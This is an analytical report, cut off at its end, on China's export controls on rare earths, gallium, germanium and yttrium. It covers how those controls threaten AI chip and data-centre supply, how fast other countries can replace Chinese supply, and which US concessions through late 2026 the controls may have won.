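Chipmakers use so little of these materials that high prices alone would hardly hurt them. A senior manager at a major American chip company told Afanasieva and colleagues that the clearest risk was more expensive magnets. Even yttrium is affordable, despite its extreme price. Japan imported 294 tons of yttrium oxide for all uses in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, a year's imports would cost around $450 million at the European price of about $1.15 million a ton, and the data-centre equipment in the IEA's estimate is worth nearly 800 times as much.

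A Chinese refiner cannot ship without a licence, however much a foreign buyer offers. Yttrium oxide is about 125 times as expensive in Europe as in China because foreign buyers can't get it out of China by offering more. In May 2026, Reuters reported that a large American company with military and civilian business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue every month because it could not get Chinese rare-earth licences, according to Wang. That company would presumably have paid almost any price for the materials.

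Chipmakers can still outbid other users for material that is already outside China. This should work fairly well for gallium, which other countries recycle and which less profitable industries could give up. It works less well for yttrium, because very little is refined outside China and some other buyers need it just as badly. Jet engine makers, for example, also need a small amount of yttrium for an expensive product.

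The opposing argument is that a machine missing one part does not work, however cheap the part. The Korean laser makers are the best example so far. They have customers and would gladly pay more for lenses, but their supplier doesn't have the germanium. However, the factory that ordered the machine may be able to keep running with older lasers or buy from another supplier. In February 2026, The Nation Thailand reported that the yttrium and scandium shortages had not yet directly disrupted chip production.

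Because the quantities are small, China could also target chipmakers while losing almost no export revenue, for example by refusing to export a few tons of scandium. Many American companies used to buy scandium through other countries, but that became harder once China required applicants for export licenses to name the final user. One American official believed that Beijing was deliberately targeting the chip industry, though slow licensing of a rarely traded metal could look much the same from outside.

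Because chipmakers need such small quantities, they could once have protected themselves by buying several years' supply of yttrium for very little money. At the end of 2024, when the price was about $6 a kilogram, 300 tons cost under $2 million. The same amount now costs over $300 million, and MOFCOM's volume limits prevent foreign customers from building reserves from new Chinese shipments.

Paying more therefore helps most in a partial shortage, when some material is still for sale outside China. It would help much less if China refused licences to all foreign buyers for a year or more. How much AI hardware the world lost would then depend mainly on how many months of coatings, gases and spare parts the largest chipmakers had stored and how quickly their suppliers could find other sources.

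## How fast can other countries replace Chinese supply?

The United States could meet most of its own demand for the main magnet rare earths by about 2030, and a few new plants could replace Chinese gallium. Most other countries will probably depend on China for heavy rare earths and finished magnets well into the 2030s. China seems unlikely to make the most advanced chips in quantity without foreign machines until the 2030s, so neither side is clearly ahead.

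### The 2010 interruption of exports to Japan

On 7 September 2010, Japan's coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Later that month, China's rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped. Carnegie Council's *Rare earths diplomacy*, a commentary from the time, describes an "informal" embargo ordered by customs officials. Beijing published no rule and denied there was an embargo. IUPUI Center for Civic Literacy's *Providing for the Common Defense* reports that the interruption lasted nearly two months, caused significant shortages in Japan, and affected the United States, which bought magnets from Japanese companies.

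The United States, the EU and Japan won a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against China, but the ruling came four years after the embargo, as FPRI's *China's monopoly on rare earth elements and why we should care* (2020) points out. The case covered China's duties and quotas on rare-earth exports to all countries, not the unwritten halt in shipments to Japan. China dropped the quotas in 2015. A similar case would be harder to win now, because China presents its controls as national security measures, which WTO rules partly exempt. The WTO's appeals body also stopped hearing cases in December 2019 for lack of judges.

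Before the ruling, a company backed by the Japanese government put about A$200 million into Lynas, an Australian firm that mines rare earths at home and refines them in Malaysia, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy*. The government also worked with manufacturers to use less. Japan's total demand for rare earths is now 30% lower than in 2010, according to the study's summary. Even so, Japan has been very short of dysprosium and yttrium in 2026, because its new supply was mostly of light rare earths and it kept buying the heavy ones from China.

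In *Rare earth elements and national security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz argues that China's alleged 2010 embargo did limited damage because new supply was already growing elsewhere, the restrictions were difficult to administer, and the market adjusted. He concludes that dependence on imported rare earths is less dangerous than many people feared.

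Some recent evidence supports this. American factories kept using gallium despite a Chinese ban, and antimony seems to have reached the United States through Thailand and Mexico. But China now requires export license applicants to identify the final user, and it prosecutes smugglers, so it can enforce restrictions better than it could in 2010. The market has also adjusted slowly this time. In November 2026, 19 months after licensing began, dysprosium still cost about 20 times as much outside China as inside it.

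Some of the new supply of the early 2010s did not last. The American company Molycorp, one of the main alternatives to Chinese suppliers, restarted the Mountain Pass mine in California. But the collapse in rare-earth prices that ended the crisis for buyers also drove Molycorp into bankruptcy in 2015.

### Capacity outside China in late 2026

It is easier to open a mine outside China than to build the plants that come after it. The IEA compares expected production with demand outside China in 2035, for the four main magnet rare earths:

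| Stage | Share of 2035 demand met by existing plants and their planned expansions | Output in 2035 if announced new projects also succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50% | over 50,000 tons |
| Refining | about 25% | under 40,000 tons |
| Magnets | well below 20% | about 18,000 tons, in 57,000 tons of magnets |

According to the press release for the IEA study *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026), existing and announced capacity together would cover only the shares in the middle column. The full text counts new projects separately, so the outlook is somewhat better than the press release suggests. Producing 57,000 tons of magnets would match China's 2025 magnet exports, but demand outside China is likely to grow by 50% in the decade to 2035, and some of the projects will fail or be late.

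Replacement of Chinese supply is furthest along for **light rare earths**. The two largest refineries outside China are the Lynas plant in Malaysia and Mountain Pass, owned by MP Materials. In the third quarter of 2026, MP produced 1,018 tons of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the main ingredient of strong magnets, 41% more than a year earlier (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). If nothing were lost in manufacturing, a year's output at that rate would be enough for roughly 11,000 tons of magnets, about a fifth of China's 2025 magnet exports.

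**Heavy rare earths** are at a much earlier stage. Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025. MP has started its first separation circuits and expected commercial production of both elements in the last quarter of 2026. It expects to add samarium and gadolinium in the first half of 2028. Separating heavy rare earths can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating light ones. According to Griffin, MP's chief operating officer warned that a minor disruption can cause a delay of several weeks. Clay deposits in Brazil and elsewhere are rich in heavy rare earths and cheaper to mine than hard rock, but their owners may still have to send the concentrate abroad for separation.

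**Magnet plants** opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025, and companies have announced about 14 entirely new ones outside China. MP's experience shows how long a plant can take after opening to supply customers in quantity. MP planned to ship its first saleable magnets to General Motors at the end of 2026 and to start supplying Apple in 2027. It expects only modest sales until the second half of 2027. Its much larger second plant, 10X, is due to start up in late 2028.

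**Gallium** output outside China was still only about 9 tons in 2025, but a planned refinery in Western Australia could add up to 100 tons a year. That is four times as much gallium metal as the United States imported in 2025, and the US government said in October of that year that it would invest in the plant. But chipmakers need extremely pure gallium, and the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that only one or two companies supply the specialised equipment for purifying it.

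**Germanium** has more producers outside China, including refiners in Belgium and Canada, but new supply depends on zinc production. Korea Zinc plans to build a larger smelter at the site of Nyrstar's existing one in Tennessee, which would recover both germanium and gallium. It is due to start in stages from 2029.

### Why private investors hold back

Rare-earth refineries are expensive relative to the size of the market. They cost about $200,000 to build for each ton of annual capacity, more than refineries for almost any other energy mineral, according to the IEA. Worldwide sales of rare earths are only about $6.4 billion a year, so a few new plants could create a glut. The IEA also finds that mineral refineries outside the leading producer countries cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.

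Suppose a company spends $300 million on a refinery that makes 1,000 tons of NdPr a year, with running costs of $70 a kilogram. (These numbers are invented.) If NdPr sells for $110 a kilogram, the company earns $40 million a year and recovers its investment in seven and a half years. At $60, it loses $10 million a year and would do better to close. A Chinese competitor with running costs of $45 would still make a profit at that price.

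Overcapacity in China could push the price this low even without a Chinese plan to ruin the newcomer. It has depressed prices in recent years and hurt projects elsewhere, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials deal marks a significant shift in US rare earths policy*. Investors can't easily insure against a price drop, because rare earths have no futures market in which a producer could fix its price in advance.

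Today's extreme prices do little to speed up new supply. Dysprosium is expensive abroad because MOFCOM restricts exports, so Beijing could bring the price down within weeks by issuing more licences. A company that starts building today would not sell anything for several years, and its lenders have to consider the price at that point. Even MP, which benefits from the shortage, doesn't expect the unusually high prices of some medium and heavy rare earths to last indefinitely.

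New plants are also hard to finance, because lenders want signed customers before they pay for a plant, but a carmaker wants to test magnets from the finished plant before it signs. Rare-earth ores contain a lot of cerium and lanthanum, which are worth little. A mine has to sell or store these, so a high dysprosium price may not be enough to make a deposit profitable.

### The price floor for MP Materials

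In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to guarantee MP a minimum of $110 a kilogram for its NdPr for ten years. Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* calls this a contract for difference, in which the government pays the gap between the market price and an agreed price. The price floor covers NdPr that MP sells or stockpiles and took effect in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Project Blue's *MP Materials and the US Department of Defence partner to expand the US rare earth and magnet industry*.

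For the last quarter of 2026, MP expected to sell about 1,000 tons of NdPr at around $100 a kilogram and to receive roughly $8 a kilogram from the Pentagon:

- Price paid by customers: about $100
- Payment from the Pentagon: about $8
- Total received by MP: about $108

The Pentagon pays the difference between $110 and a benchmark price, rather than MP's own selling price, so the payment is not $10. If all the NdPr qualified for the full amount, a payment of $8 implies a benchmark of about $102. The quarter would cost the government about $8 million.

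That cost depends heavily on the benchmark price. If MP sells 4,000 tons a year, the Pentagon would pay:

| Benchmark price per kg | Payment per kg | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $50 | $200 million |
| $80 | $30 | $120 million |
| $102 | $8 | $32 million |
| $110 or more | none | none |

If the price fell to $60, MP could therefore keep operating, and the American government would bear the loss. Chinese producers would also lose revenue on everything they sell. A producer without a price floor would have to compete with both cheap Chinese material and MP's protected output. The joint price floor that Teer proposes for Europe and its partners would protect more producers, but the governments would have to agree on how to share the cost.

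The Pentagon also guaranteed that defence and commercial customers will buy all the 10X plant's magnets for ten years after it is built, according to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials announces transformational public private partnership with the Department of Defense*. The Payne Institute describes this as a commitment to buy 7,000 tons a year, but commercial customers can buy whatever the Pentagon doesn't want. The Pentagon also guarantees the plant operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) of $140 million a year at full capacity, or about $20 per kilogram of magnets, rising by 2% annually. By November 2026, customers had contracted for all of the plant's planned output, according to MP's chief executive.

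Cash grants are a cheaper way to raise a refinery's returns than a price floor. For a typical rare-earth refinery outside China, the IEA estimates that price support raises the annual return on investment by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government $18 million a year, while cash grants raise it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million a year. Each percentage point therefore costs about $2.7 million a year with grants and $7.5 million with price support. But a grant helps build the refinery and doesn't protect it if the price collapses ten years later, which is what lenders fear most.

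Manufacturers could pay for much of this themselves. Rare earths make up around 40% of the cost of a magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would make a car only 0.1% more expensive. But each carmaker can save a little money by buying cheaper Chinese magnets, while the whole industry shares the benefit of having a second supplier. The IEA therefore also suggests rules or tax credits that favour products with a minimum share of material from outside the dominant producer.

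### Stockpiles

Countries can build a stockpile sooner than a refinery. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could buy a year's worth of the magnet rare earths and magnets they import from China for a little over $2.5 billion. Storage, financing and other running costs would be about $200 million a year, mostly for finished magnets. Because magnets come in so many shapes and grades, it makes more sense for the companies that use them to keep the stocks, while governments can more easily hold oxides and metals.

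In February 2026, the United States announced a much larger plan called Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals for civilian manufacturers. Its planned funding is about $12 billion, including a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank. Project Vault covers many minerals, so its funding is not directly comparable with the smaller plan's, but the two amounts suggest that money is not the main obstacle for rare earths.

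Finding material to stockpile is the harder part. MOFCOM's caps on general licences stop foreign customers from building reserves with new Chinese shipments, and a government that bought scarce yttrium in Europe today would leave less for the factories that need it. Stockpiles are easiest to fill when supply is plentiful, but that is when governments have the least political reason to pay for them. The IEA's estimate also leaves out yttrium, germanium and tungsten, the materials that chip factories seem most likely to run short of.

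### The $60 billion estimate and forecasts for the 2030s

The IEA estimates that meeting all demand for magnet rare earths outside China without supply from China would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Nearly half would go to refining, around a third to magnet plants, and the rest, roughly a fifth, to mines. The total includes announced projects that are not yet funded.

This investment of $6 billion a year is small for governments. TSMC alone planned at the start of 2026 to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. But $6 billion is almost as much as the world's annual rare-earth sales, so private companies are unlikely to invest that much without public support.

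In the available forecasts, most countries won't have adequate non-Chinese supply before the 2030s. *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025), a Reuters analysis of IEA data carried by Vinachem, found that China would still supply about 60% of the world's main magnet rare earths in 2030, while the United States could meet about 95% of its own demand from domestic sources. Both figures depend on projects finishing on time, and they cover only four elements, which don't include yttrium or scandium. Teer is more pessimistic and concludes that American, Japanese and especially European efforts are not on track to replace either the volume or the range of Chinese materials over the next decade.

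Recycling will contribute little before then. It could reduce the need for newly mined magnet rare earths by up to 35% in 2050, but about three-quarters of today's recycled material is scrap from magnet factories, most of which are in China. Electric cars and wind turbines won't supply many old magnets until the vehicles and turbines are scrapped. Using less rare earth material is faster, as Japan showed after 2010, but Japanese manufacturers have already made many of the easiest savings.

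### Bans on exporting processing technology

China's technology bans make new plants slower and more expensive to build. The December 2023 restrictions cover nearly every stage from leaching heavy rare earths out of clay to coating finished magnets, according to the IEA. A foreign company has to develop its own process or license one from the few firms outside China that have their own.

Equipment is a major obstacle to replacing Chinese supply. Machines for making rare-earth metals, alloys and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China and often take two to three times as long to arrive. One example is the equipment for grain boundary diffusion, in which a manufacturer coats a magnet with a little dysprosium or terbium and heats it so that the element spreads along the boundaries between the magnet's crystals. This makes the magnet heat-resistant with much less heavy rare earth.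 Only one company outside China supplies the equipment, at about 12 times the Chinese price, and patents protect much of the process.

Some of the knowledge other countries lack doesn't come with the equipment. Refiners separate rare earths by repeatedly mixing an acidic solution with an organic solvent, and they need data on how each element divides between the two liquids. These data differ from one ore to another and are scarce outside China. Magnet makers need to learn by trial and error how to heat and cut their particular alloys. If Notice 62 took effect, it would make it harder to hire Chinese engineers who already have this knowledge.

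The effect of the bans is hard to separate from that of China's industrial lead. The IEA attributes the gaps in cost and delivery time mainly to the industry's concentration in China, and those gaps would exist even if Beijing allowed every sale. The bans probably delay newcomers in heavy rare earths and magnets the most. They matter less to companies with their own methods, such as Lynas in refining or Japan's Shin-Etsu and TDK in magnets. MP's progress with heavy rare earths also shows that the bans don't block progress completely.

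Over time, the bans could weaken China's position because they give foreign companies a reason to develop alternatives. The American firm ReElement is working on a method that separates rare earths in columns of solid resin instead of solvent tanks, and Aclara has opened a pilot plant in Virginia. Companies still have to build full-scale plants after a successful pilot, so these methods are unlikely to change supply much before 2030.

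### Replacing minerals and replacing chips

China's dependence on foreign chips and machines will also take years to end. The hardest machine to replace is ASML's EUV lithography system. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in about 2019. China should be faster, since it knows that the method works and has reportedly hired former ASML engineers, but it also has to replace specialised suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other parts.

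Roughly, the two sides compare as follows. The dates without a named forecast are estimates from the evidence above.

| To be replaced | Who has to replace it | Plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Countries outside China | Late 2020s |
| Main magnet rare earths for American demand | United States | About 2030 (Reuters) |
| Heavy rare earths and magnets for most other countries | Countries outside China | Mid-2030s, with heavy public investment |
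| Yttrium | Countries outside China | Unclear |
| Older kinds of chip | China | Largely replaced already |
| EUV machines | China | First working chips 2028 to 2030 (Reuters), mass production in the 2030s |

The dates for minerals refer to whole markets, and AI needs only a small part of each. A thousand new AI data centres a year would need roughly 8,500 tons of magnets, and MP's two plants are meant to produce 10,000 tons a year at full capacity. Carmakers and the military will want most of those magnets, but governments could give data centres and chipmakers priority in an emergency. For the AI industry alone, magnet supply could therefore be adequate several years before the mid-2030s.

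Yttrium is a greater risk because a chip factory needs all its inputs. How soon chip production is secure therefore depends on the essential material whose Chinese supply takes longest to replace, and there may be no good published forecast for that material.

China has more partial solutions available. Its factories can make AI processors with older lithography machines, although this takes more steps and yields fewer working chips. A Chinese company can also use several weaker processors in place of one strong one and pay for the extra electricity. Advanced memory is harder to do without, because even a weaker processor needs it.

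Catching up in chips is also harder because the leading companies keep improving. If a Chinese factory matches today's best TSMC chips in 2032, it will probably still be behind TSMC. China has to improve faster than companies that spend far more each year than the whole rare-earth industry earns. Other countries can catch up in minerals mostly by paying for plants and waiting for them to work, since dysprosium from a refinery that opens in 2032 will be as useful as dysprosium is now.

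Over ten years or more, the countries that make the chips have the advantage, provided they keep paying for mineral supply when prices fall. But if a sudden cut-off came in the next two or three years, China would have the advantage, because its data centres could keep running the chips they already have, while foreign chip factories would begin to run out of coatings and gases within months.

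## What has China obtained by using its controls?

In 2025, China's mineral controls very probably won it renewed access to US chip-design software and the suspension of a US rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. Washington had imposed each of these restrictions only weeks earlier. The mineral controls may also have helped to lower tariffs and reopen sales of older Nvidia chips, though both have other good explanations. China's controls have not loosened the bans on the most advanced chips and lithography machines, and they did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls again in November 2026.

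### Moves and countermoves since 2022

| Date | Measure by the US or an ally | Chinese answer | What each side later withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Complaint to the WTO | Nothing |
| Mid-2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking machines | Licences for gallium and germanium | Nothing |
| October 2023 | US tightens its chip controls | Licences for graphite | Nothing |
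| December 2024 | US tightens them again | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | China suspended the ban in November 2025; the US controls stayed |
| April 2025 | US adds a 34% tariff, then another 91 points | Matching tariffs, and licences for seven rare earths | Both cut tariffs in May; the licensing stayed |
| May 2025 | US cuts off chip-design software, ethane and aircraft technology | Agrees to process rare-earth licences | US lifted these curbs by early July |
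| 29 September 2025 | US extends its blacklists to affiliates | Six notices of 9 October | Both suspended their measures |
| 30 September 2025 | Dutch government freezes the Chinese owner's control of the chipmaker Nexperia | Stops exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants | China let exports resume; the Dutch suspended their order |
| November 2025 | Japan's prime minister says Japan could intervene over Taiwan | Curbs on dual-use exports to Japan from January 2026 | Nothing |
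| November 2026 | US restricts remote access to AI chips | Threatens countermeasures, but extends its suspensions | Nothing |

Neither side made any concessions until 2025. China's controls on gallium, germanium and graphite raised costs for foreign buyers, but no government relaxed a chip control because of them. The first withdrawals came after April 2025, when China restricted rare earth exports to every country and some factories stopped production. This suggests that rare earths gave Beijing most of its bargaining power. But the United States also had a new president in 2025, and both sides imposed very high tariffs, so the rare earth controls may not explain every concession.

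### Chip-design software

When the United States and China agreed in Geneva on 12 May 2025 to cut tariffs, China promised to suspend or cancel the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. Rare-earth exports recovered slowly. By the end of May, Washington had told the three main suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers, blocked three ethane shipments and paused licences for sales to the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC. The trade scholar Cui Fan, translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, cites foreign media reports that Washington took these steps to press China over rare earths.

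In London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to review and approve qualifying licence applications, and the United States agreed to remove a series of restrictions. The software suppliers could serve China again by early July.

There is good evidence that minerals led Washington to lift the software ban. It imposed the ban because of rare earths and lifted it in a deal about them. Lobbying by the software suppliers, who surely wanted their Chinese customers back, does not explain why Washington lifted the curbs on ethane and aircraft technology at about the same time.

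China gained very little software from this, since it only regained the access it had in mid-May. The precedent may matter more, because Washington had long insisted that its export controls concerned national security and were not open to negotiation. According to Cui, the London talks were probably the first in which Washington gave Beijing any response on the controls.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

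In April 2025, Washington barred exports of the H20, a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July, and within days the company announced that the government would start issuing licences.

The best evidence that minerals played a part is that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that month that the H20 decision was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. But Lutnick was defending an unpopular decision against critics in Congress, and the magnet deal was a convenient justification. Huang's meeting with the president would explain the timing just as well. The US government also stood to gain money from the sales. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China.

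Some American officials and lawmakers also saw a strategic case for selling China weaker chips. John Moolenaar, a congressman who opposed the H20 sales, proposed in August 2025 that any chip Washington approved be only slightly better than the best China could make. He wanted to take customers from Chinese chipmakers while keeping China's total computing capacity below 10% of America's. A government that accepted this argument might sell China some chips even if China had no rare earths.

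Beijing may not have valued the H20 much. Cui observed that between July and August 2025 the Chinese government became less hopeful that the United States would ease its controls. It began to put more weight on chip security and on protecting its own chipmakers from American competition.

The H200 is a bigger concession, but there is weaker evidence that China's mineral controls won it. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell this chip, roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. American rules had kept chips of this class out of China for years, so the decision reversed a long-standing restriction rather than one Washington had just imposed. However, Trump announced it more than five weeks after the summit in Busan, South Korea, and the terms that the White House published after the summit don't mention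 Nvidia's chips. Good relations with Beijing may have made the decision easier, and the US may have wanted them partly because it feared another rare-earth cut-off. But Huang's lobbying, the revenue and Trump's liking for deals could explain the decision even if minerals played no part.

Events in November 2026 also favour the lobbying explanation. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) calls Huang perhaps the strongest proponent in Washington of selling AI hardware to China. He resigned on 12 November over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and four days later the administration published new chip restrictions. Nvidia's influence had changed that week, while China's control of rare earths was the same. However, the scandal also drew attention to a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, which may have prompted the restrictions. Trump has since moved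 to reinstate Huang, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

### The rule on affiliates

Cui estimates that the American affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from just over 1,100 to many thousands, because it also covered firms at least half owned by companies already restricted. China responded ten days later with its own package of rare-earth export controls.

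At the Busan summit on 30 October, China paused its new rare-earth controls in exchange for what Beijing said was an American agreement to roll back the affiliates rule, according to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) confirms the American concession and lists both suspensions as part of the same deal.

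The dates also support the link. Both governments suspended their measures for a year in November 2025. When the year was up, both extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027, the United States through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). American companies had their own reasons to dislike the rule, since some could no longer tell which trading partners it covered and had stopped doing business with them. Their objections may have made the suspension easier to grant, but they don't explain why its dates match China's.

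Of the alleged concessions, this one has the clearest link to minerals. It is also easy to reverse, because the United States suspended the rule without repealing it, so it can come back into force in January without new drafting.

### The terms of the summits

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have met four times since October 2025. The published results were:

| Summit | What China obtained | What China gave |
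|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Tariffs 10 points lower; affiliates rule and port fees suspended | October controls suspended; general licences promised; soybean purchases; action on fentanyl chemicals |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Tariff cuts agreed in principle; by its own account, a guaranteed supply of aircraft engines and parts | 200 Boeing aircraft; $17 billion a year of farm goods; by the American account, action on mineral shortages |
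| Washington, September 2026 | A share in reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade; a longer truce | Its own share of the tariff cuts; the same truce |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" | Nothing announced |

The tariff cuts are the hardest to attribute to China's export controls. The US "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods had reached 125% by April 2025, and the Geneva agreement left 10% in force. Rare-earth shortages were then only a few weeks old. China had raised its own tariffs to match, and duties above 100% were enough to stop much of the trade between the two countries, which hurt American importers regardless of any magnet shortage. The official justification for the 10-point cut at Busan was China's promise to stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl, since Washington had imposed that tariff over the drug.

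The Busan summit mostly undid the changes of the previous two months. It returned the two countries to their position before September, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit*. The White House was wrong to describe China's promised general licences as the "de facto removal" of every mineral control since 2023. MOFCOM kept the licence requirements, and yttrium and dysprosium became even scarcer abroad in 2026.

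By May 2026, the United States was asking for help with the same problem. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China "will address" American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on processing equipment. S&P Global (2026) noted that China's follow-up statements did not mention any such promise. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026), which compares the two governments' accounts, found nothing about chip restrictions in either. The United States received no yttrium from China in May or June.

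The Washington summit in September did not settle the dispute over export controls. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions neither minerals nor chips, though the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, American demands still included easing the rare-earth curbs, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

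China has therefore been able to bargain repeatedly with the same restriction. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing has learned to fulfil its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. China has followed the same pattern in farm trade. It should reach its soybean target for 2026, but AsiaOne reports that most of the other farm purchases it promised have yet to happen.

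Beijing also applies its concessions narrowly. At Busan it agreed to suspend or remove its blacklisting of certain American companies. It has suspended the measures against 16 of them and extended that suspension by two months, but Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence before shipping dual-use items to these companies, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

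After Busan, Trump predicted that the one-year deal would be "very routinely extended", Transport Topics' *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* reported. The two governments extended it by only two months, so Washington must soon ask for another extension.

### What did not move

Several American and allied restrictions have survived all of China's mineral controls:

- **EUV lithography machines.** The Netherlands has never let ASML ship one to China, and none of the published summit terms mentions them.
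- **The most advanced AI chips.** Washington still bans their sale to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).
- **High-bandwidth memory.** The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China wanted Washington to relax these controls. The published terms of the later summits contain no such relaxation.
- **The blacklists themselves.** Washington suspended the extension to affiliates, but the original listings stayed.

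The US concessions on software and affiliates have the clearest link to minerals. Washington gave up the least by making them, because both restrictions were new and few plans yet depended on them. The H200 decision gave China much more computing power but has the weakest link to minerals. No public evidence shows that China has traded minerals for the removal of a long-standing chip control.

Some members of Congress instead want to tighten export controls on China. One Senate proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

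### New American chip controls in November 2026

Teer credits China with a larger success than any of these. In his account, Beijing's squeeze on supplies stopped all new American restrictions on technology transfers. If so, China's main gain would be invisible, because it would be the rules that American officials considered and then dropped.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, offers some evidence of this restraint. The company was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump thus came close to admitting that the threat of Chinese retaliation had deterred the United States, though he did not mention minerals, and China could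 have retaliated in other ways.

Whatever restraint there was ended that month. Teer finished his draft in April 2026 and could not have known about the rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes:

1. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a set threshold. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
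2. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

The rule closes a loophole important to Chinese AI developers, who had been renting American chips abroad that they could not buy at home. The Commerce Department normally writes such rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury has led the trade talks with China, so the officials who know the truce best apparently thought it would survive the rule.

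So far they have been right. China's foreign ministry had threatened countermeasures against American restrictions, and the new restrictions led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to halt certain shipments to Chinese buyers. Yet on 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It may have decided that retaliation would hurt China too much, or it may be keeping its strongest measures for the negotiations before the truce ends on 10 January. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

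### Japan and the European Union

Japan is the clearest case of China using minerals against an American ally for a political reason. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Late that month, The News International noted that it was unclear whether Japan would get the same relief as the United States. Teer reports that in early 2026 China punished Japan by stopping all exports of certain critical materials to it. Japanese imports of yttrium and dysprosium were still far below normal months later.

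If Beijing wanted Japan to back down, its continuing restrictions suggest that it hasn't succeeded. But it may care more about the effect on other governments. Officials in Seoul or Manila deciding what to say about Taiwan can now see how China responded to Japan's statement. Outsiders can't easily measure this effect, because ministers rarely explain why they kept quiet.

Japan's case is less informative about chip controls. The dispute was over Taiwan, so we can't infer from it whether Japan would lift its restrictions on chipmaking machines under pressure. But it shows that an ally can endure a severe shortage of a few materials for most of a year without publicly reversing its position.

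The EU came under milder pressure in July 2025, when its leaders met Xi in Beijing during the first rare-earth shortages. According to Teer, China had been using licences to seek concessions in unrelated areas, including the removal of the EU's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The EU left the summit with its tariffs in place and a promise of a better procedure for urgent licences, but most of the applications that European companies had brought to their chamber of commerce were still pending in September. In 2026, the EU sanctioned 14 companies from China and Hong Kong despite its dependence on Chinese minerals.

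China had more success against the Netherlands. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government froze the management rights of Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech. Cui says the government acted under American pressure and cited the affiliates rule; the government said it was worried about how the company was run. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish simple chips used by carmakers worldwide. It allowed shipments again after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

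This is the best example of an American ally retreating when China withheld something, though China withheld finished chips rather than minerals. Teer expects more cases like it. He counts 11 more materials that China dominates but has not yet put under export controls, and more than 800 items on China's dual-use list, including chemicals and semiconductor wafers.

### Teer's reading and Kemp's

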